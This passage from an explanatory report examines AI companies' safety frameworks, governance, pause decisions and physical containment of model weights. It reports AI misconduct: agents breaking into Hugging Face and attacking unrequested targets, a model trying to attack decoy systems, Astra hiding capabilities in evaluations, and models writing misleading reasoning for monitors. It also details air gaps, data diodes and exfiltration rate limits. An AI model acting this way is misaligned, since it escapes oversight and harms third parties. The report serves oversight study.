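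The other two companies have made similar allowances. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protections (*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI*, 2025). It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed and to announce any adjustment publicly (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

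### What "highly capable" means

Both of Anthropic's promises to delay depend on the phrase "highly capable". A model qualifies if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. It does so if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. It also does so if the overall pace of AI progress doubles, compared both with the pace expected without AI's help and with the fastest sustained pace seen before AI contributed much. The doubling counts only if automation is plausibly a substantial cause and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

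Doubling here means making two years of progress in one. Suppose that each year developers normally triple the computing power they use, and better methods triple what each unit of it can do. A normal year then brings a ninefold gain, and a doubled year brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

Anthropic revised this definition on 8 July 2026 to settle how it applies when progress by human researchers slows but AI help makes up the difference, keeping the overall pace level. Even if AI were then responsible for half of all progress, the threshold would not be crossed. The change fits the threshold's purpose of catching a runaway acceleration, but it also makes the threshold harder to reach. It took effect a week before the 15 July cut-off for the models in the August Risk Report.

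In the public version of that report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two, and it thought it plausible that the true figure was above two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, read the private version and calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Two weeks after METR published, Anthropic had activated part of its policy, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt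 säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). It is unclear whether METR's review had anything to do with this.

Applying a threshold of this sort takes more judgement than reading a pressure sensor in a tank, and two careful groups can look at the same evidence and disagree about whether the model has crossed it. In February, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but conceded that the conclusion required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

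### What the companies loosened and tightened

Anthropic keeps a public changelog, which makes changes to its policy the easiest to trace. The 2024 version extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. In May 2025 it narrowed the security standard for models that could help with chemical or biological weapons to exclude theft of the model weights by sophisticated employees. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard.

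Anthropic had sensible reasons for each change. It found that testing every three months pushed its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. It also reasoned that people trying to make weapons are more likely to get help by tricking the public version of a model than by stealing its weights. But Anthropic loosened a rule about a week before the rule first applied, so it can't expect outsiders to assume the timing was a coincidence.

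The same changelog records rules that became stricter, most of them about openness. The Risk Reports are new, and at least 200 employees must see each one unredacted, so they can object if the public version is misleading. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the management line, can demand an external review and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic also publishes dated safety goals, which it describes as targets rather than hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal method for finding ways around its weapons filters that worked at least as well as everyone in its public reward program combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives the completion date as 6 October 2026, almost three months early.

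OpenAI's 2025 rewrite also narrowed its framework in one area and expanded it in another. It removed persuasion from the tracked dangers, which Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported as giving up mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing and reported that OpenAI's own o3 model had recommended bringing persuasion back at least as a research category. Five months after the rewrite, Google DeepMind reached the opposite conclusion and added harmful manipulation to its own thresholds. OpenAI's rewrite also gave much more space to misaligned models in use inside the company. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed that addition but complained that OpenAI generally did not state how sure it had to be that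 a safeguard worked, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

### Have the companies kept to their own rules?

Most of the documented departures are small. Anthropic's 2024 review listed a round of tests finished three days late, a set of tests replaced without updating the policy, and tests in one area that were not designed to show the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that these lapses had little effect on safety, then rewrote several of the rules it had missed. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish its safety documentation until weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking an international pledge it had signed.

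A company that writes its own safety framework is well placed to explain afterwards what it meant, as OpenAI did in a dispute in February 2026. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken both its framework and California law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI rated High for cyber. The framework linked that rating to extra safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself, and OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods.

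A company can also follow the procedure but rely on weak evidence. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. In a review that May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions, and it had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It was reassured by its own tests and by the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

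Independent ratings are low, though they measure the quality of companies' policies more than whether companies follow them. In its AI Safety Index of December 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. No company got more than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that surpasses people. The institute campaigns against the race to superintelligence and grades harshly. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that grades risk management as a percentage, also gave low scores in 2025. Its highest was 35 percent, for Anthropic.

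### What the laws add

GovAI notes that the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU.

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has applied to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using computing power above a very high threshold. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and avoid making materially false statements about their models' risks. They can change the framework at any time, as long as they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. The legislature first passed a version that would have banned developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the removal of that ban before she signed the act.

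The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a code of practice published in July 2025 gives them a way to show that they comply. Signing the code is optional. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. That chapter requires a company to define in advance which risks it will accept, send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, usually bring in outside evaluators, and hold back any model whose risks go beyond what it said it would accept.

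| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |
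| Left to the company | Thresholds, safeguards and when to halt | The same | Where to draw the line of acceptable risk |

None of these laws limits how dangerous a model may be. California can fine a developer for breaking its own promises, which gives cautious developers a reason to promise less. The fine is also small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to build a leading model. The EU's fines are large enough to matter to any company, but the AI Office has been able to impose them on these developers only since August 2026, so there is little experience of enforcement so far.

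The companies have also separated what the law requires from what they promise voluntarily. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices meet the Californian and European rules. Its Preparedness Framework remains the basis for those practices and includes others that go beyond the rules. Anthropic also covers SB 53 in a separate compliance document. A promise that appears only in a voluntary policy is probably harder to enforce, although a company that misled the public about it could still break California's rule on false statements.

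### Outsiders inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators usually got a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. It points out that the July breakout into Hugging Face's systems happened much earlier in development, so no test of the finished model could have caught it. The risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an outsider cannot see from a copy of the model.

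Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that a team from METR now had access much like an employee's. Six METR staff have company laptops, desks and the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk teams use, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and details of how Anthropic builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

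METR's most important publication so far, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), had wider redactions than that. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its conclusions. It found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI's contribution probably accounted for most of the acceleration. When a committee of the British parliament asked for the full report, Anthropic refused. White (2026), who runs the company's UK and Ireland business, explained in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted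 that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

The reason for secrecy is valid, because publishing a way to speed up AI research would be harmful if fast AI research is the danger. But the public has to trust METR's word and Anthropic's choice of what METR could show. A regulator with a legal right to see the evidence and a duty to keep it secret would avoid this problem.

OpenAI's program is narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, lists four organisations, each with its own assignment. METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor training, mainly to benefit OpenAI's own researchers.

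Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert their developers' controls and whether anyone would notice. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm.

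Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has the shortest assignment. Its staff have six weeks from early December to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behavior. They take no payment, and OpenAI approved each of them in advance. They will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may publish nothing about such models, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says the arrangement is not comparable to employee-level access.

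Other researchers agree. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the program because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but thinks it falls short of Altman's pledge. That seems right. All four groups are competent, but the restriction on internal models is the most worrying one, because OpenAI has its most capable models internally before it releases them.

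Who pays the evaluator is a further difficulty. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though it said when it announced the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Anthropic is therefore its inspector's customer and can choose another inspector next year, whereas at Pirbright the ministry that inspected the laboratories was also their customer.

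### Can a company bind itself?

The main objection to safety frameworks is that the company writes the rules, evaluates its own work and can change the rules when they become inconvenient. Embedded assessors improve the evaluation, at least where they can publish their evidence, but they have no say over where the thresholds are set or whether the company halts.

Defenders reply that a framework works before anyone is hurt and can change as fast as the technology. In their best example, Astra, OpenAI restricted its own work within days of a worrying test result, although no court had ordered it to and no one had been hurt. A legislature could hardly have written the right cyber threshold in 2023, since Anthropic's own first attempts at thresholds that year needed replacing within about a year. A written policy also gives employees specific commitments to cite when they think their managers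 are cutting corners.

This speed is the best reason not to write detailed thresholds into statute, because tests and safeguards should change as knowledge improves. It is a much weaker reason to let a company withdraw a promise to stop, since such a promise is useful only if it holds when the company would lose a lot by stopping. Anthropic withdrew its unconditional promise after less than two and a half years, before the situation it feared had arisen, as it acknowledges in its new policy. Its argument about careless rivals may well be correct. If so, no single company can make a binding promise to halt, however sincere its leaders are. Anthropic draws roughly that conclusion, and would prefer third parties to judge whether each frontier developer's safety arguments are good enough.

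## Will a company's leaders stop a dangerous model?

If an AI company cannot bind itself in advance, its response to a bad test result depends heavily on who is in charge at the time. In 2026, company leaders delayed or dropped several models without an order from a court or agency. Those delays mostly lasted weeks. A longer halt would cost the company much more, while most of the harm it prevented would have fallen on other people, so leaders have less reason to stop than the public has to want a halt.

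### Who has the power to say no

Chief executives, or managers they appoint, normally decide whether to train or release a model. The legal structure above them matters when someone wants to overrule their decision.

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI's business under terms that the company agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025. The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them, and the directors can dismiss the chief executive. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. On safety questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, not shareholders' profits. On paper, this is the strongest check at any of the three companies. But when the arrangement began, nearly the same people sat on both boards,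 including the chief executive, Sam Altman. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, was an exception and sat only on the foundation's board. The foundation's directors also choose their own successors.

Anthropic divides control between a trust and its seven founders, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) it filed before its shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake, elects and can remove a majority of the directors. The founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1 percent of the vote on most other matters, including the choice of the remaining directors.

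The trustees can block some of the company's decisions, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). But Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that the filing denies them authority over daily management or strategy. To force a halt, they would usually have to persuade or replace the directors, who would then have to instruct or dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. That could take too long in an emergency.

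A vacancy can weaken the trust further. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the blogger loops (2026) counted three directors chosen by the trust in early October, three chosen by shareholders and one seat the trust had yet to fill. Under the rules at the time, Amodei, as chief executive, broke ties, so he could have decided whether to release a model if the two groups had disagreed.

The founders' voting power is far larger than their financial stake. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, and together they own roughly a tenth of the company, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Their voting power protects them from investors who want faster releases, but it also means that investors who wanted a halt could not force one. The special share lapses once the group that holds it has had fewer than three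 founders for 90 days.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic until then, because they and the employees can together overrule the trust. He also sees the trust as being more for good governance than for AI safety. Its four trustees in October were the head of a health charity, the head of a security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. They are well qualified to question a chief executive, but they would probably need outside help to judge a disputed alignment test.

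Google DeepMind has the most ordinary structure. It belongs to Google, which Alphabet owns. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, can hold a model back, but Alphabet's management can overrule or replace him. Alphabet's shareholders elect its board, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the votes. DeepMind spent years negotiating for more independence before Google ended the talks in 2021.

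| Company | Who can halt a model | Who can remove them | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chief executive and company board; for releases, also the foundation's safety committee | The foundation removes company directors; its own directors choose their successors | Largely the same people on both boards |
| Anthropic | Chief executive and board | The trust removes most directors; the founders control the vote on the rest | The trust acts indirectly, and founders and employees can overrule it |
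| Google DeepMind | Its chief executive, and the management and board of Alphabet | Alphabet's shareholders, among whom two founders have most of the votes | No separate body with legal control over safety |

### The OpenAI board crisis of 2023

OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023 but failed to keep him out. They sat on a nonprofit board that controlled the company, and investors had no vote on it. The board said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Staff revolted and investors pressed for his return (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*), and he was back four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him left.

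More than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many also expected to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put that deal in doubt. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him, but they could not run OpenAI without its researchers or Microsoft's computers.

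An independent review found that the dismissal came from a breakdown in trust and not from concern about product safety, so it did not test whether a board can stop a dangerous model. The directors also gave staff very little explanation. A board that halted one model and showed employees alarming test results might keep their support. But any board that wants to overrule a popular chief executive still depends on the company's staff and investors, and the OpenAI Foundation's newer powers do not change that.

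### What leaders did in 2026

In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, the company paused some of its frontier training, including part of Astra's. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the pause lasted two weeks while engineers strengthened the isolation and monitoring of the training systems. Smaller-scale work then resumed under stricter controls. OpenAI kept larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra on hold for longer, and restarted the main one on 28 August, six days before it released Astra.

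By then OpenAI had new evidence from a test in which it gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and watched whether they would attack nearby decoy systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra's result is less reassuring than it looks, because OpenAI designed and judged the test itself and Astra can sometimes hide its capabilities during an evaluation. Still, the leaders had set conditions for restarting and waited until they thought the company had met them. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove Altman in 2023, called the pause a positive sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). She argued that companies should take as long as they need to meet reasonable safety standards.

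That August, by contrast, Anthropic's leaders said the company did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report. The report also described a system called Model 2. Anthropic had no plans to release it, but staff were already using it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

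Holding back a release is therefore different from stopping a model, because it protects against customers who would misuse the model but does much less about a model that misbehaves inside the company. The main driver of the Hugging Face breach was a research model that OpenAI used only internally, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

In September, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a large group of agents in the Hugging Face breach had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but no better aligned group could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He argued that an extra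 year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan has three steps. The first is to embed outside evaluators, and it is the only step Anthropic committed to taking alone. The second is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, which would need government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. The third is an agreement with authoritarian governments. Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

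Hall reported that Elon Musk and Altman quickly backed the call. This required little of them, since most of the plan waits for governments or competitors to act. In its filing the next month, Anthropic was more cautious about slowing down. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the company will take no steps on its own to pace itself beyond the embedded evaluators. He also finds that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to rivals if it fails at this. Amodei had written in the September essay that having AI improve AI must be pursued "very carefully, if at all".

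By late November, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their strongest internal models could be released safely. Mills (2026) reported this in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, citing more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates. The sources said the models had proved difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests, and that some of the most advanced hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the monitors. Some staff thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit first.

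OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. It also rejected the idea that keeping a model internal makes it safe. Two dozen anonymous people cannot represent thousands of colleagues, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter. But their account of hidden reasoning fits what OpenAI had published about Astra, and neither company denied in its reply that the models were hard to control.

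Six days after the Axios report, Amodei paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic had been a public company for less than two weeks, but the need to please new shareholders did not prevent the decision. The founders held a majority of the votes, which may have made it easier.

### When stopping pays

A simple calculation shows why a company and the public can disagree about a halt even when they agree on the facts. Stopping is worthwhile when

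chance that the alarm is real × share of the harm that stopping averts × size of the harm > cost of stopping.

Suppose a halt costs $50 million, the possible harm is $10 billion, and stopping would avert half of it. If the alarm is real, stopping saves $5 billion. The halt is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the alarm is real exceeds

$50 million ÷ $5 billion = 1 percent.

At exactly 1 percent, 99 of every 100 halts would turn out to be unnecessary. The 100 halts would cost $5 billion in total, and the one necessary halt would save $5 billion. A leader who followed this rule would look wrong nearly every time, so it would be hard to keep following.

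Now suppose the company itself would bear only 5 percent of the harm, through lawsuits, repairs and lost customers, while still paying the whole cost of the halt. Stopping then saves the company only $250 million if the alarm is real, so its threshold is

$50 million ÷ $250 million = 20 percent.

If the chance of harm is between 1 and 20 percent, a halt benefits society but loses the company money. At 5 percent, for example, stopping prevents $250 million of expected harm, but the company would have borne only $12.5 million of that.

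The cost of a halt depends on how much of the business stops. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day, so $50 million is less than seven hours of sales. Two weeks without any sales would cost about $2.6 billion, though this overstates the loss because many customers would come back. At that cost, and with the same $10 billion harm, the public would want a halt only if the alarm were more likely than not to be real. If the harm were $200 billion, closer to what Amodei fears, the public would want a halt if the alarm had at least a 2.6 percent or so chance of being real, while the company would want one only if the chance were at least about 52 percent.

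Stopping one evaluation or training run is much easier to justify than withdrawing every product, because it disrupts little and may prevent as much damage. So OpenAI's on-call staff probably took a large risk to avoid a small disruption when they let a suspicious evaluation continue in June, weeks before the Hugging Face breach.

The formula leaves out what customers lose during a halt, including defenders who use the model to find security flaws. Counting their losses raises the public's threshold. It also leaves out that sales lost to a competitor hurt the company but hardly hurt society. The chance that the alarm is real is a matter of judgment, and NASA's managers and engineers differed by a factor of a thousand over the risk of losing a shuttle. With a disagreement that large, the choice of estimate would decide almost any case. Putting a price on harms such as human extinction makes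 little sense, although the gap between the company's share of the harm and everyone else's remains.

The same costs explain why Michael Vermeer of RAND told Hall that companies have little incentive to use a kill switch. Better engineering can make a shutdown less disruptive, for example by letting staff stop one model without interrupting the others, but it can't do much about sales lost to competitors.

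### Why a rival makes stopping harder

A pause by one company averts less harm if another company releases a similar model anyway. Suppose a rival's release cuts the share of harm averted in the first example from half to 5 percent. The public's threshold then rises from 1 to 10 percent. Pausing would save the company $25 million even if the alarm were certain to be real. Since a pause costs the company $50 million, no evidence of danger would make it profitable.

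Economists call this a collective action problem because each party does better by continuing, although all would be better off if everyone stopped. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares it to the best-known case, the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects each gain by betraying the other, but if both do so, they end up worse off than if both had stayed silent.

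The same figures produce this result with two companies. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a $10 billion harm is coming, and each company would bear 5 percent of it, so each expects to lose $150 million. If both pause, they avert half the harm. If only one pauses, the other does the same damage anyway. Pausing costs a company $50 million in sales, which its rival picks up if the rival continues. The first company's expected losses are then:

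| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Company pauses** | $125 million | $200 million |
| **Company continues** | $100 million | $150 million |

The company loses less by continuing, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same potential losses, so both continue and each loses $150 million, rather than the $125 million each would lose if both paused. The public has much more at stake, because a joint pause would prevent $1.5 billion of expected harm at a cost of $100 million in lost sales.

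Something similar happened in early 2026, in a dispute over how the military could use AI. Anthropic lost the US Defense Department as a customer after refusing its terms on safety grounds. The department cut its use of Claude and labeled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns.

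Governments can make the same argument about each other. Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) that the US Treasury's position in September was that America could not pause because China would not. That is a reasonable objection to a long halt by one country, but a weak objection to stopping a single model that has just attacked another company.

The table also exaggerates how hard it is for a company to pause. It shows two companies making a single decision with no way to make a deal, but AI companies make such decisions every few months, watch each other closely and can answer one pause with another. OpenAI paused in the summer while Anthropic carried on, which the table would not predict, though the delay was short and OpenAI could still sell Astra in September. If outside evaluators could confirm that every company was keeping its promises, each would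 have less reason to fear that a rival was cheating. Amodei's first step is meant to provide that confirmation, but evaluators cannot make a competitor join.

### What makes leaders more willing to stop

Liability makes a company pay for more of the harm it causes. In the first example, if courts made the company pay for 25 percent of the harm instead of 5 percent, its threshold for stopping would fall from 20 to 4 percent. States were already applying legal pressure in August 2026, when Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and other states asked it to preserve documents. But a lawsuit usually comes after the damage, and victims may struggle to prove which model caused it. Liability is weakest against the largest harms because a company can't pay more than it owns. One worth $1 trillion could cover at most a twentieth of a $20 trillion catastrophe.

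Concern about reputation can influence a company faster than the courts can. OpenAI and Anthropic were both trying to convince investors that they were growing quickly while assuring governments that their models were safe, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A serious accident would damage both claims. But a public pause can alarm customers, and a leader who worries mainly about appearances may prefer to hide a bad result.

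Employees have more direct influence, because a frontier company depends on a few researchers who can easily find other jobs. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that became necessary. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI lost several senior safety staff around that time, including its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without the pause.

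Staff pressure does not always favor caution, as OpenAI's directors learned in 2023. Employees who own shares lose money when a halt lowers the company's value, and when employees resign over safety, fewer critics remain at the company. Staff pressure is most likely to help when employees can see the test results and have a protected way to object before a release.

Leaders also learn of a problem before anyone outside the company, and they can pause training within hours without proving their case to a judge. This advantage depends on bad news reaching them, but several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

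## Can an advanced AI system be physically contained?

Physical barriers appeal to people who doubt that executives will stop a dangerous model in time, because a barrier already in place doesn't depend on anyone making a costly decision when the danger arises. Engineers know how to confine a model and its weights much more tightly than AI companies now confine theirs. But the tightest designs suit a model that a few hundred people use, and the companies earn most of their money from models that many millions use.

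### From thought experiments to floor plans

Researchers wrote about confining AI long before any system needed it. Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, defined the problem and proposed a protocol for a more secure environment, though he hoped only that it might delay harm from an AI far more intelligent than people. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined an "oracle", a confined system that acts on the world only by answering questions. A related paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, rated oracles safer than unconfined AI but "not particularly safe". The people asking the questions could be tricked or come to depend on the answers.

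*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) takes up the more practical question of how to safely test artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities across most tasks. A careful team will want to test such a system before using it, but the test itself may be dangerous. The paper sets out what a container for these tests must do, distinguishes light, medium and heavy containment, and discusses the drawbacks and limits of air gaps.

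The most detailed recent plans come from security specialists. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted a design for sites that could protect model weights from the world's best-equipped spies. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project that includes security engineers from frontier AI companies. They treat a model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider threat and expect many of the same barriers to work against it, but this first version has no measures aimed specifically at misaligned AI. Unlike most thieves, a model starts inside the site, with whatever access its work requires.

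### The barriers around the weights

The outer barrier in the draft is an air gap around the network where a company develops, trains and internally uses its most sensitive models. The network can connect several sites, but only over encrypted links, each passing through two encryption devices from different manufacturers. Using different manufacturers is a standard defense against common-cause failure, because a flaw in one manufacturer's device does not open the link.

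This air-gapped network contains "weight enclaves", which hold the weights and the machines that need direct access to them for training or inference. Each enclave occupies a single building and has no network link to any other enclave. Only software that staff have tested and approved may run there. Experiments designed by an AI model run on restricted machines elsewhere in the network, so that researchers can try out code without a full human review each time.

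The rooms follow US government rules for handling intelligence secrets. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell, and shielding blocks radio signals. There are no wireless devices, and no windows unless a safety code requires one. Staff enter through a pair of interlocking doors that stop anyone from following a colleague in. Two people with the highest clearance must be present at all times, and everyone else needs an escort. These rules address the risk of a person walking out with a disk, which no network barrier can stop.

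Some data still has to cross the boundary. A one-way link, also called a data diode, is hardware that carries data in only one direction, such as an optical fiber with a light source at one end and a sensor at the other. An outbound link lets staff outside the boundary monitor a system without letting anyone there send it instructions, and an inbound link brings in training data without letting anything out. However, an attacker can plant material in the incoming data that corrupts a model. Thiergart and colleagues propose screening all outside data in a separate area, but they concede that no existing method reliably catches a sophisticated attack.

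A one-way link also can't support questions and answers, which need traffic in both directions. For that traffic, the draft relies on a hardware limit on how fast data can leave.

### How long a terabyte takes to leave

The limit works because weights are large and answers are small. The time it takes for a complete copy of the weights to get out is

size of the weights ÷ outgoing rate.

If a model's weights occupy one terabyte (a trillion bytes), copying them out at 10 megabytes a second takes about 28 hours, so a thief who started on a Friday evening could finish before Monday. At 100 kilobytes a second, it takes about 116 days, which gives the security team almost four months to notice. Weights of 250 gigabytes would take only 29 days at the slower rate, so engineers have to set the transfer limit for each model. The draft does not yet give figures.

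A rate of 100 kilobytes a second is ample for a research team, since it carries about 17,000 words a second at about six bytes a word. But if 10,000 AI agents shared the link, each would get 10 bytes a second, or fewer than two words. Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping work that produces a lot of data inside the enclave, and removing a model's written reasoning from its answers before they leave. Any software that monitors this reasoning would then have to run inside the enclave too.

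If the model serves a billion people and writes 1,000 words a day for each, it produces six terabytes of text a day, six times the size of the weights. A connection with that capacity could transmit all the weights in four hours, so a data limit high enough for the service would no longer protect them. Spreading the service over many data centers reduces the traffic from each one but puts copies of the weights in many more buildings. A model in public use can have guards, filters and encryption, but it cannot be disconnected from outside networks.

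A limit on outgoing data also does little to protect know-how. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that the methods for building a better model are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that a short conversation can pass some of them on. Someone with stolen know-how would still need the computers to train a model, but wouldn't need the weights.

### RAND's five security levels

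"SL5" in the draft's title stands for Security Level 5, the highest of five levels that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues (2024) defined in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND Corporation report. Each higher level corresponds to a stronger attacker. The report also identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a system that holds weights, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, the security company that co-wrote the report.

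| Level | Attackers the system should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
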